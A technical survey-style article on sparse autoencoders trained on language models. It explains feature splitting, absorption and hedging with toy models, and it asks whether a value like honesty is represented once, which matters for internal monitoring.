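# Feature splitting in sparse dictionaries and when a value in a language model counts as one

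## Sparse dictionaries and the claim that a value is represented once

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. Suppose one entry in a small dictionary is active whenever a chatbot gives honest advice on any subject. A researcher then trains a second SAE on the same chatbot, with a dictionary sixteen times larger, and finds three entries in place of that one, one each for honest medical, legal and personal advice. The chatbot has not changed, which raises the question of whether it has one value or three.

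Whether a model represents a value once matters to anyone who wants to monitor the model's internal representations. If all honest advice draws on one representation, a detector built from medical conversations should also work on legal ones. If honest advice draws on three, the detector may fail on legal conversations, and testing it only on medical data would not reveal the problem.

From here on, a *latent* is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a *feature* is a property that the language model itself represents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the dictionary's entries because it still has to be shown that they match the model's features. In the invented case, the number of latents went from one to three, but the number of features is an open question.

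### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). A list of $n$ numbers is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers. Most work on this subject assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is roughly a sum of directions, one per property, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. If the hypothesis holds for honest advice, there is a direction for it, and activations lie further along it when the advice is honest.

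A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model probably has to represent many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by letting directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few properties are present at once. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, in which two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each feature is either 0 or 1. If only one is present, the sign of $h$ identifies it. If both are present, $h$ is zero, just as it is when neither is present. When each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, both are present with probability $p^2$, so this ambiguity seldom causes errors for rare features.

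Superposition is still a disputed hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it in the image model InceptionV1, where many neurons in the last layer each seemed to have several unrelated functions. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis about networks in general. If it holds up, there is less need for a learned dictionary.

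### What an SAE computes, and what the researcher chooses

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers and returns $m$ latent activations:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

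The function $\sigma$ turns negative values (and in some designs small positive ones) into zero, so most latents are off most of the time. Latent $i$ fires on $\mathbf{x}$ if $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss small:

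$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly. Some designs add a term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

The researcher chooses two quantities in these equations, the dictionary size (or width) $m$ and the sparsity. The researcher sets the sparsity through $\lambda$ or, in TopK designs, by fixing the number of latents that may fire on each token. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a single layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. It also introduced the term feature splitting for what happens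 in the invented case, where several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller one.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents. It has no term for whether the language model uses a latent's direction, or for how many latents a value should get. Bricken and colleagues raised the underlying question of whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, though they thought it suggestive that similar features appear in different models. Their team at Anthropic has since moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards work expected to benefit safety sooner, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

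### Finding and testing a direction without a dictionary

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can skip the dictionary and compute a supervised direction from labelled examples. A linear probe is a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$, fitted so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ predicts the label from the activation. A difference of means is simpler. It is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses this kind of contrast, between a chatbot's activation in its default character and the mean over many other roles it can play, such as *poet*, *zealot* or *pirate*.

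Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors match in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because it works equally well on probe weights, mean differences and decoder directions, researchers can use it to compare the results of quite different methods.

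Geometric agreement between directions does not show whether they affect the model's behaviour, so researchers test this by intervening while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Ablation removes the activations' component along a direction, or switches off a single neuron or latent.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, steered Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks. They used the model's choices to score how much it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict those scores. Then they added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The model picked the favoured task about 1% of the time at one end of the steering range and about 99% at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

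Interventions are needed because a network may not use a property that can be read from it. Shi and colleagues point out that linear probes can read many functions of the input even from randomly initialised networks. They also describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so the neuron in the larger model contributed very little even though it detected French well.

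### The unification claim and its rival

According to the unification claim, value-driven behaviour in different contexts draws on one shared internal representation. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) defend a strong form of this claim in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values to support or oppose, and extracted the direction along which its activations varied most. Position along this axis correlated with the model's verdicts at 0.892. They then tested the claim against a modular account, on which separate machinery handles each kind of judgement, so steering one kind should leave the others mostly unchanged. Steering along the axis shifted the model's classification of news headlines as positive or negative, and in other tests it changed answers to factual questions. They conclude that "good" and "true"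 share a dimension. But nearly all of these tasks require a verdict for or against something, so the shared axis may have more to do with giving a verdict than with any particular value.

The claim is harder to pin down because "value" has more than one meaning in this literature. *The Value Axis* (2026) uses the word roughly as reinforcement learning does, to mean how well things are going. In one experiment, the paper trained 50 models to prefer particular words. The axis was most active on the preferred word in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterward. The paper interprets this as a sign of a global representation of value, linked both to what a model prefers and to its confidence in the task. In most trials after training, though, the axis was still more active on some other word. A model could also have a global representation of how well things are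 going while representing honesty about medicine separately from honesty about law.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a different kind of support, based on behaviour. It treats a model's choices as if they came from a utility function, which scores every outcome on a single scale. More capable models more often chose the outcome with the highest score. We would expect this from a unified value system, but we cannot tell from the choices how many internal parts produce them.

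The best-known opposing view is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of people. The summary accompanying *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) describes values as influences on decisions that are activated by particular contexts and shaped by past reinforcement. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to tell a joke. These thoughts generalise into a "friendship shard", which influences decisions when friends are around and may be dormant otherwise. Applied to language models, the theory suggests that honest medical advice and honest legal advice could have separate origins in training and remain separate computations.

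When two shards keep undercutting each other, each brings about less of what it steers toward, so some who work with shard theory expect capable agents to settle on a common policy, perhaps even on one explicit utility function. Others doubt that shards bargain in this way. At the end of 2022 the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. A latent that fires in only one context looks like a candidate, which is part of why feature splitting is relevant to the dispute.

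The same disagreement has come up over personas, the characters that a model can adopt. Gilg and colleagues took their probe, trained on the default assistant, and applied it to the model while it played an evil character. The two characters' preferences correlated at −0.146, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have failed to predict the evil character's. Its predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at +0.243, which is weak but well above that baseline. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the preference representation "largely shared across personas"; the later one reports only that some preference information transfers. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* is closer to the rival view. It extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under different personas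 and found that the encoding of the same trait depended materially on the active persona.

### Three readings of "one representation"

Some of this disagreement is about the facts, and some arises because people use "one representation" to mean at least three different things.

The claim that a value is represented once can mean that it has *one latent* in an SAE. To check this, someone trains an SAE and counts the latents for the value. By this count, the invented chatbot has one representation of honest advice with the small dictionary and three with the large one.

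It can mean *one direction*, or one subspace. Here the question is about geometry, and three latents can still share a direction in part. Suppose each of the three decoder directions is the sum of a common part $\mathbf{c}$ and a part specific to medicine, law or personal life, and suppose the specific parts all have length $s$ and are perpendicular to $\mathbf{c}$ and to one another. The cosine similarity between any two of the latents is then

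$$\frac{\|\mathbf{c}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{c}\|^2 + s^2}$$

If the common part is as long as the specific part, the similarity is 0.5. If it is three times as long, the similarity is 0.9. There is no standard threshold for how much overlap is enough, so somebody has to choose one. Subspaces matter here because some properties may not fit on a line. Shi and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week appear to lie on a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, but it would be odd to call that two representations of the week.

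It can also mean *one causal role*, where the same internal thing produces the behaviour in every context. To test this by intervening across contexts, a researcher might steer with a direction computed only from medical conversations and check whether legal advice changes, or ablate the common part $\mathbf{c}$ and check whether honesty drops in all three areas. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. The lowest level requires only that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. Near the top, an intervention has to change behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed, and at the top, the account has to predict results it was not fitted to. They warn that one level does not necessarily imply the next.

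The number of causal roles also depends on how one describes them. When Gilg and colleagues steered their model along the preference direction while it played the evil character, it became more evil. When it played the default assistant, the same steering changed its behaviour without making it measurably more evil. The direction may well have a single role if that role is described as promoting whatever the current character favours, but it has at least two if they are described as promoting or restraining harm.

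Answering the question on one reading does not settle it on the others. A single latent can reconstruct part of an activation that later layers ignore, in which case that part has no causal role. Conversely, the chatbot's three latents could have perpendicular directions, with no common part, and a later layer could still feed all three into a single computation that keeps the advice honest. Anyone who compared only the directions would see separate shards and miss that they had merged.

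## Theory: why dictionary size changes the number of latents for one value

An SAE can learn three latents for honest advice from a model that represents honesty only once. Replacing a general latent with several specialised ones often lowers the SAE's training loss, even if the model uses the same direction for honesty in every context. A small made-up example shows this.

### Three values in ten contexts

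Suppose a model represents three values (honesty, kindness and fairness) and ten contexts (medicine, law, cookery and so on). Each has its own direction in activation space, a vector of length 1, and all thirteen vectors are perpendicular to one another. Every input combines one value with one context, so its activation is

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{c}_j$$

There are thirty possible inputs. By construction, the model represents honesty once, along $\mathbf{v}_1$.

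One possible dictionary has thirteen latents, one per vector. Two of them fire on each input, both with an activation of 1. Many SAEs use the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations, which is 2 here. Another possible dictionary has thirty latents, one per combination, with decoder directions $(\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{c}_j)/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps their length at 1, which SAE designs often require because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions. Only one latent fires on each input, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the L1 penalty is about 1.41.

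Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the loss is lower with thirty latents. Honesty has one latent in the smaller dictionary and ten in the larger one, although the model is the same. Leask and colleagues make this point with three colours and three shapes, which take six latents if each colour and each shape has its own, and nine if each combination does.

A penalty of 1.41 is also the lowest that any perfect reconstruction can reach here, as long as the decoder has no bias. The latents' contributions have to add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, and a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. An ordinary encoder can implement the solution if each combination latent has encoder weights $\sqrt{2}(\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{c}_j)$ and a bias of $-\sqrt{2}$. Each latent then outputs $\sqrt{2}$ on its own combination and zero on inputs that share only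 the value, only the context, or neither.

The sparsity setting matters as well as the width. A TopK SAE that allows one active latent per token can reconstruct the grid only with the dictionary of thirty combinations. If it allows two, both dictionaries have zero error, so their loss is the same.

Widths between 13 and 30 give a mixture of general latents and latents for particular combinations. With twenty latents, an SAE could keep the thirteen general ones and use the other seven for combinations. If a combination makes up a share $q$ of the inputs, giving it a latent of its own lowers the average L1 penalty by about $0.59q$, so the most common combinations lower it the most. But if "honesty in medicine" has its own latent, the general honesty latent must be inactive on medical inputs, or the reconstruction would contain honesty twice.

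Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made an early version of this argument and pointed out another problem. If an SAE has three latents and the data has three features, two of them common and often present together, training may use the latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", and leave out the rare third feature. This raises the reconstruction error on the few inputs that contain the third feature, but lowers the sparsity penalty on the many that contain both common ones.

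Till was responding to Bricken and colleagues, who found one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose in a dictionary of 512 latents. In a dictionary of 16,384, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that larger dictionaries might be converging on the model's true features, which would be very fine-grained. Till suggested that the same latents could also appear if the model has just a few features, such as "the", "mathematics" and "topology", because a larger dictionary has room for more of their combinations.

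They would also fit a model with no general honesty, in which each of the thirty combinations has its own perpendicular direction, but the geometry would differ. In the grid, two honesty latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share $\mathbf{v}_1$, and all thirty decoder directions lie in a 12-dimensional subspace. In the model without general honesty, the similarity would be 0 and the directions would span thirty dimensions.

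Under some definitions, a dictionary no longer represents a value once that value is split across several latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs, which an SAE detects if at least one single latent fires on essentially all of them. By this definition the thirteen-latent dictionary detects honesty and the thirty-latent one does not, because each latent in the larger dictionary covers a single context. But checking whether any of ten latents is active would still identify honesty in the larger dictionary. The definition misses this because it allows for latents that fire together (an "and") but not for alternatives (an "or"), and a split value is a set of alternatives.

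The training data also limit what an SAE can separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. An SAE trained only on honest medical answers would have no basis for separating honesty from medicine. Even the full grid does not determine the individual directions, because adding the same vector to every value direction and subtracting it from every context direction leaves all thirty inputs unchanged. Differences such as $\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_2$ also stay the same under this change.

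Splitting can happen even when there are no combinations to find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes data with two clusters in 100 dimensions. An ideal SAE would presumably have two latents, one pointing at each cluster's centre. But Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of 1,000 random latents has a lower loss than the best two-latent one for every penalty weight up to about 7. This is probably because the data are mostly noise. The squared length of the noise averages about 100 per input, against 4 for the cluster centre, so extra latents can lower the loss by reconstructing noise. Real activations have more structure, but the example shows that more latents need not mean more features.

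### Absorption: a general latent with gaps

The gap in the general honesty latent is an example of feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for cases where one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child. In the chatbot, honest advice would be a parent and honest medical advice a child, if the model represents honest medical advice as a feature.

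Their toy model has four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 is present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at a strength of 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on sums of these features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, still on 5% of all inputs.

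The dictionary still learned features 2 and 3 correctly. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction but now fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1. The latent for feature 1 fired at the right times, but its decoder direction had become the sum of features 0 and 1. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the parent latent would miss the errors, which all occur on inputs where it doesn't fire.

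Chanin and colleagues also prove that this lowers the loss. The general and specific features have perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general latent has encoder weights $\mathbf{g} - \delta\mathbf{s}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{g}$. The specific latent has encoder weights $\mathbf{s}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}$. Only three kinds of input can occur.

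| Input | Probability | General latent | Specific latent | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | $1 - P_g - P_{gs}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathbf{g}$ alone | $P_g$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ | $P_{gs}$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $2-\delta$ |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g} + (\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$$

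which is exactly right for every $\delta$. The average penalty is $P_g + (2-\delta)P_{gs}$, and it falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. With the toy model's probabilities ($P_g = 0.20$ and $P_{gs} = 0.05$) it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent is completely silent whenever the specific feature is present.

The proof depends on the absence of the fourth case, in which the specific feature occurs alone. In that case, the specific latent would wrongly add $\delta\mathbf{g}$ to the reconstruction, and the error would penalize absorption. The four-latent SAE did well on independent features for this reason and because it had no spare latents to represent combinations.

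Shi and colleagues note that the proof compares SAEs within a single family, so it does not show that the best SAE overall absorbs. They also note that it assumes perpendicular features of equal strength and an SAE without biases, and that it lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. The result does not depend on that last assumption. If we rescale the direction to length 1, the penalty when both features are present becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The grid has the same two values.

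Further toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues relaxed other assumptions. When the parent feature's strength varied a little, the parent latent still fired when both features were at full strength, but at 0.22 instead of 1. It dropped to zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. So absorption can be partial, and it can happen even if the child doesn't always occur with its parent. Absorption also appeared in a TopK-style SAE with no L1 penalty, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another feature.

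Someone monitoring the chatbot could therefore be relying on a latent labelled "honest advice" that responds to legal and personal advice but misses medical advice, even though the model's honesty direction is active in all three. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

### Hedging: one latent for several features

Large dictionaries can split a value across several latents, but trusting the single latent in a small dictionary is also risky. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, and some of the features are correlated, training mixes several of them into one latent.

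Their simplest SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features. When the features occur independently, the latent matches the more common one, here called the parent. They then let the other feature, the child, occur only with the parent, on 20% of the inputs where the parent is present. The latent now includes about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

The size of the mixture follows from minimizing reconstruction error. Suppose the parent is always present and the latent reads and writes along the same direction. If that direction is the parent's, the error is 0 when the parent is alone and 1 when the child is also present, which averages 0.20. Tilting the direction to 0.24 parts child per 1 part parent slightly worsens reconstruction on the common parent-only inputs but greatly improves it on the rarer inputs with both. The average error falls to about 0.15, the minimum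 for a single direction.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help in this case. The child never occurs without its parent, so including the child does not make the latent fire more often. A strong enough penalty did remove the mixing when the features were only positively correlated. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature, and the penalty again made no difference. Two latents were enough to recover both features when they were merely correlated, but when one feature implies the other, adding a second latent leads to absorption.

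Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider dictionaries, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower ones. Shrinking a dictionary until honesty has just one latent may therefore produce a latent that mixes honesty with other features. If most of the honest answers in the training data are medical, the single "honesty" latent will probably also represent medicine. It would activate more strongly on honest doctors than on honest lawyers, and steering with it would push the model towards medical talk.

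Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the evidence for hedging in real models is indirect. Chanin and colleagues took SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 new latents to each, and trained them further. For comparison, they also trained the original SAEs on the same text without adding latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now got its own latent, its decoder direction should move along the new latents' directions by more than chance. It did at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. This fits hedging well, though the measure doesn't identify which features the old latents had mixed.

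Whether a mixed latent is a mistake also depends on the model. Shi and colleagues point out that networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves. If a chatbot has a single direction for honesty and caution, a latent that mixes the two describes the chatbot correctly, even though we have separate words for them.

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five features, with an average of two present per input, and gave the SAE five latents. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five features. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started from the correct solution, training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature.

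They repeated this with 50 features, of which 11 are present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. Anyone choosing between SAEs by reconstruction error at that sparsity would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many latents are still correct.

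The proposed check is to choose the L0 at which the decoder directions are, on average, closest to perpendicular. In toy models, this picks the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b, it agrees with the L0 at which small groups of latents work best as classifiers, and it suggests that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. In the grid, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions is 0 for the thirteen-latent dictionary and about 0.19 for the thirty-latent one, so the same check would favour the general latents. But the check relies on the model's features being nearly perpendicular. If a model's directions for honesty and kindness overlap, preferring perpendicular latents could be misleading.

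### What the best possible dictionary looks like

Several papers from 2026 study in general which dictionaries minimise the loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, whose encoder always finds the best activations. Its main result is a condition that the latents of an optimal dictionary must meet.

For two latents, A and B, we subtract the mean from B's activations and rescale them so that "off" becomes −1. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest of these rescaled values on inputs where A is off. Otherwise a small change to the latents would lower the loss.

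Suppose B is on for 10% of inputs, always at the same strength, and is independent of A. Its rescaled values are −1 when off and 9 when on. Both values occur while A is off, so the condition allows every angle. Now suppose A is "dog" and B is "labrador". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its only value is −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. A parent and its child therefore cannot both have faithful latents in an optimal dictionary.

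Features that vary freely while the others are off easily meet the condition, and so do mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular directions. Splitting "dog" into breeds turns a hierarchy into such categories. Dorrell interprets absorption the same way, with the parent latent, which fails to fire on some dogs, meaning "a dog of none of the other listed breeds". A similar condition on what the dictionary leaves out leads to hedging. An optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent has to mix some of the labrador direction into "dog", even when the two directions are perpendicular.

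Dorrell also gives a test for whether adding a latent would lower the loss, and we can apply it to the grid. In this version of the loss, the penalty is $2\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. The best activation for a latent is then too small by $\lambda$, because the last bit of accuracy costs more than it is worth. An extra latent helps if the error on any input is longer than $\lambda$. With thirteen latents, two perpendicular latents each fall short by $\lambda$, so the error has length $1.41\lambda$ and more latents would help. With thirty, one latent falls short by $\lambda$ and splitting stops. (This keeps the decoder bias at zero.)

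The number of latents stops at thirty only because the grid is so regular. If some answers are more honest than others, the ratio of $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{c}_j$ varies, and each ratio gives a new direction that could have its own latent. With unlimited width, there is an optimal dictionary with one latent for every data point. So we cannot expect to find the true number of honesty latents by widening the dictionary until the count settles.

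Real SAEs show some sign of following this theory. Dorrell tested one trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations of the theory's conditions among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE did produce violations on French text and computer code, often between latents that had become parent and child in the new data. A dictionary is thus fitted to a body of text as well as to a model. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an SAE to be optimal.

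Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when one general latent is cheaper than several specific ones. In their model each child has the direction $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the shared parent direction and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the child's own part. All of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $\alpha$ measures how distinctive the children are. The loss charges $\lambda$ for each active latent, however strongly it fires. Suppose $k$ children are present at once. Using a latent for each child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

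$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $k = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.25 \times 4/3 \approx 0.33$, and at that penalty both options have a total loss of about 1.33. The threshold is 0.5 for two children and approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. It is infinite when only one child is present, which is the case most like the grid, where an input has just one context. A general honesty latent would then never have the lower loss, however large the penalty on an active latent, provided the dictionary has room for all the specific latents.

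Zhang and colleagues found the formula accurate in all 30 synthetic settings they checked, but that check mostly compares the same two losses again. Trained SAEs are a better test, and they switched roughly where the formula predicted in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean that the children disappear into a shared parent direction, leaving one general latent. Chanin and colleagues use it to mean that a specific latent takes over part of the parent's role, leaving a gap in the general latent, so a result about one kind of absorption does not carry over to the other. *HiPACE* also describes hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, and rules it out because the two directions agree closely in its SAEs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But in *Feature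 Hedging*, hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike and a mismatch is a sign of absorption, so close agreement is not evidence against hedging.

This theory describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does, using 256 known features in 64 dimensions, some of them in parent-child pairs. For a single pair, the ideal dictionary provably has one latent for the parent and one for parent and child combined. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, covering 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings. None recovered the full set of features, and none had a latent that combined two features in the predicted way, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common method on all 165 combinations, gave the same result, and doubling the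 training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

This is a reason not to read features off an SAE just because it reconstructs well, but it may not apply to well-tuned SAEs. Plascencia used a plain design with no mechanism for reviving unused latents. The trained SAEs had about 75 to 120 latents active on each input, where the data contained 4 to 8 features, and even the strongest penalty did not reduce that number. They were far from the sparse solutions the theory describes.

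## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model

In theory, a larger dictionary can have more latents for a feature that the model represents only once. To see what happens in practice, researchers train several SAEs on the same model and match up their latents. The studies below compare latents for things like encoded text, place names and famous people. One study also found latents for lying and sycophancy, but none followed a value from one dictionary to another, so applying their results to honesty or kindness requires a further argument.

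### Encoded text and San Francisco

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary computer data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model, a single latent fired on all base64 text. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three base64 latents, which together covered the same text, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

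One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but it responded especially strongly to a token that is the base64 encoding of six spaces in a row, which was a clue to what set it apart. When the researchers decoded the strings that activated each latent most, only those for the third contained readable text.

The next tokens that a latent makes more likely are easy to work out in a one-layer model. The letter and digit latents promoted mostly the same tokens, except that the digit latent promoted digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to how the model's input is split into tokens. Two digits in a row normally form one token, so the token after a single digit is probably something else.

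The model therefore uses the distinction, which is not just an artifact of the larger dictionary. But this doesn't show that the model has three base64 features. A model with one direction for base64 and another for "the last token was a single digit" would make the same predictions, because a latent that combines the two directions also combines their effects. Similarly, we would expect a latent for honest medical advice to promote medical words whether the model has a separate feature for medical honesty or combines a general honesty feature with a medical one.

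Bricken and colleagues followed three latents for technical writing into the larger dictionaries, linking latents that fired on similar tokens. Some latents split, but others merged, so a narrow latent could have more than one broad ancestor, and the links didn't form a tree. Combinations of concepts would produce this pattern, since a latent for "honesty in medicine" would descend from both a latent for honesty and a latent for medicine.

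In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents nearby, while the smallest had nothing similar in that area.

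The nominal sizes overstate the number of working latents, because many latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents in the three dictionaries were dead in this sense, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working ones. Each dictionary therefore had roughly one San Francisco latent per million working latents. This is a single example and could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the count depended on the number of working latents and not on a fixed number of San Francisco features.

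Concepts that came up more often in text were also more likely to get their own latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. If values behave in the same way, honest medical advice will get its own latent in a smaller dictionary than honest beekeeping advice will, because people write more about medicine. The number of honesty latents would then depend partly on how often people write about each topic.

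### Stitching: moving latents between dictionaries

These examples came from looking through latents by hand. Leask and colleagues made the comparison systematic with a method they call SAE stitching. They add the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably had that information already, and the stitched SAE now includes it twice.

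Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues first sort the latents into two classes. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They class the latent as *novel* if the cosine similarity is below a threshold, and as a *reconstruction latent* if it is above, meaning that it represents information the smaller dictionary already represents. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, based on which latents tended to lower the error when added.

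The GPT-2 dictionaries range from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) have no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smallest dictionary's error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error is also higher on "make sure", but the gap is half as big.

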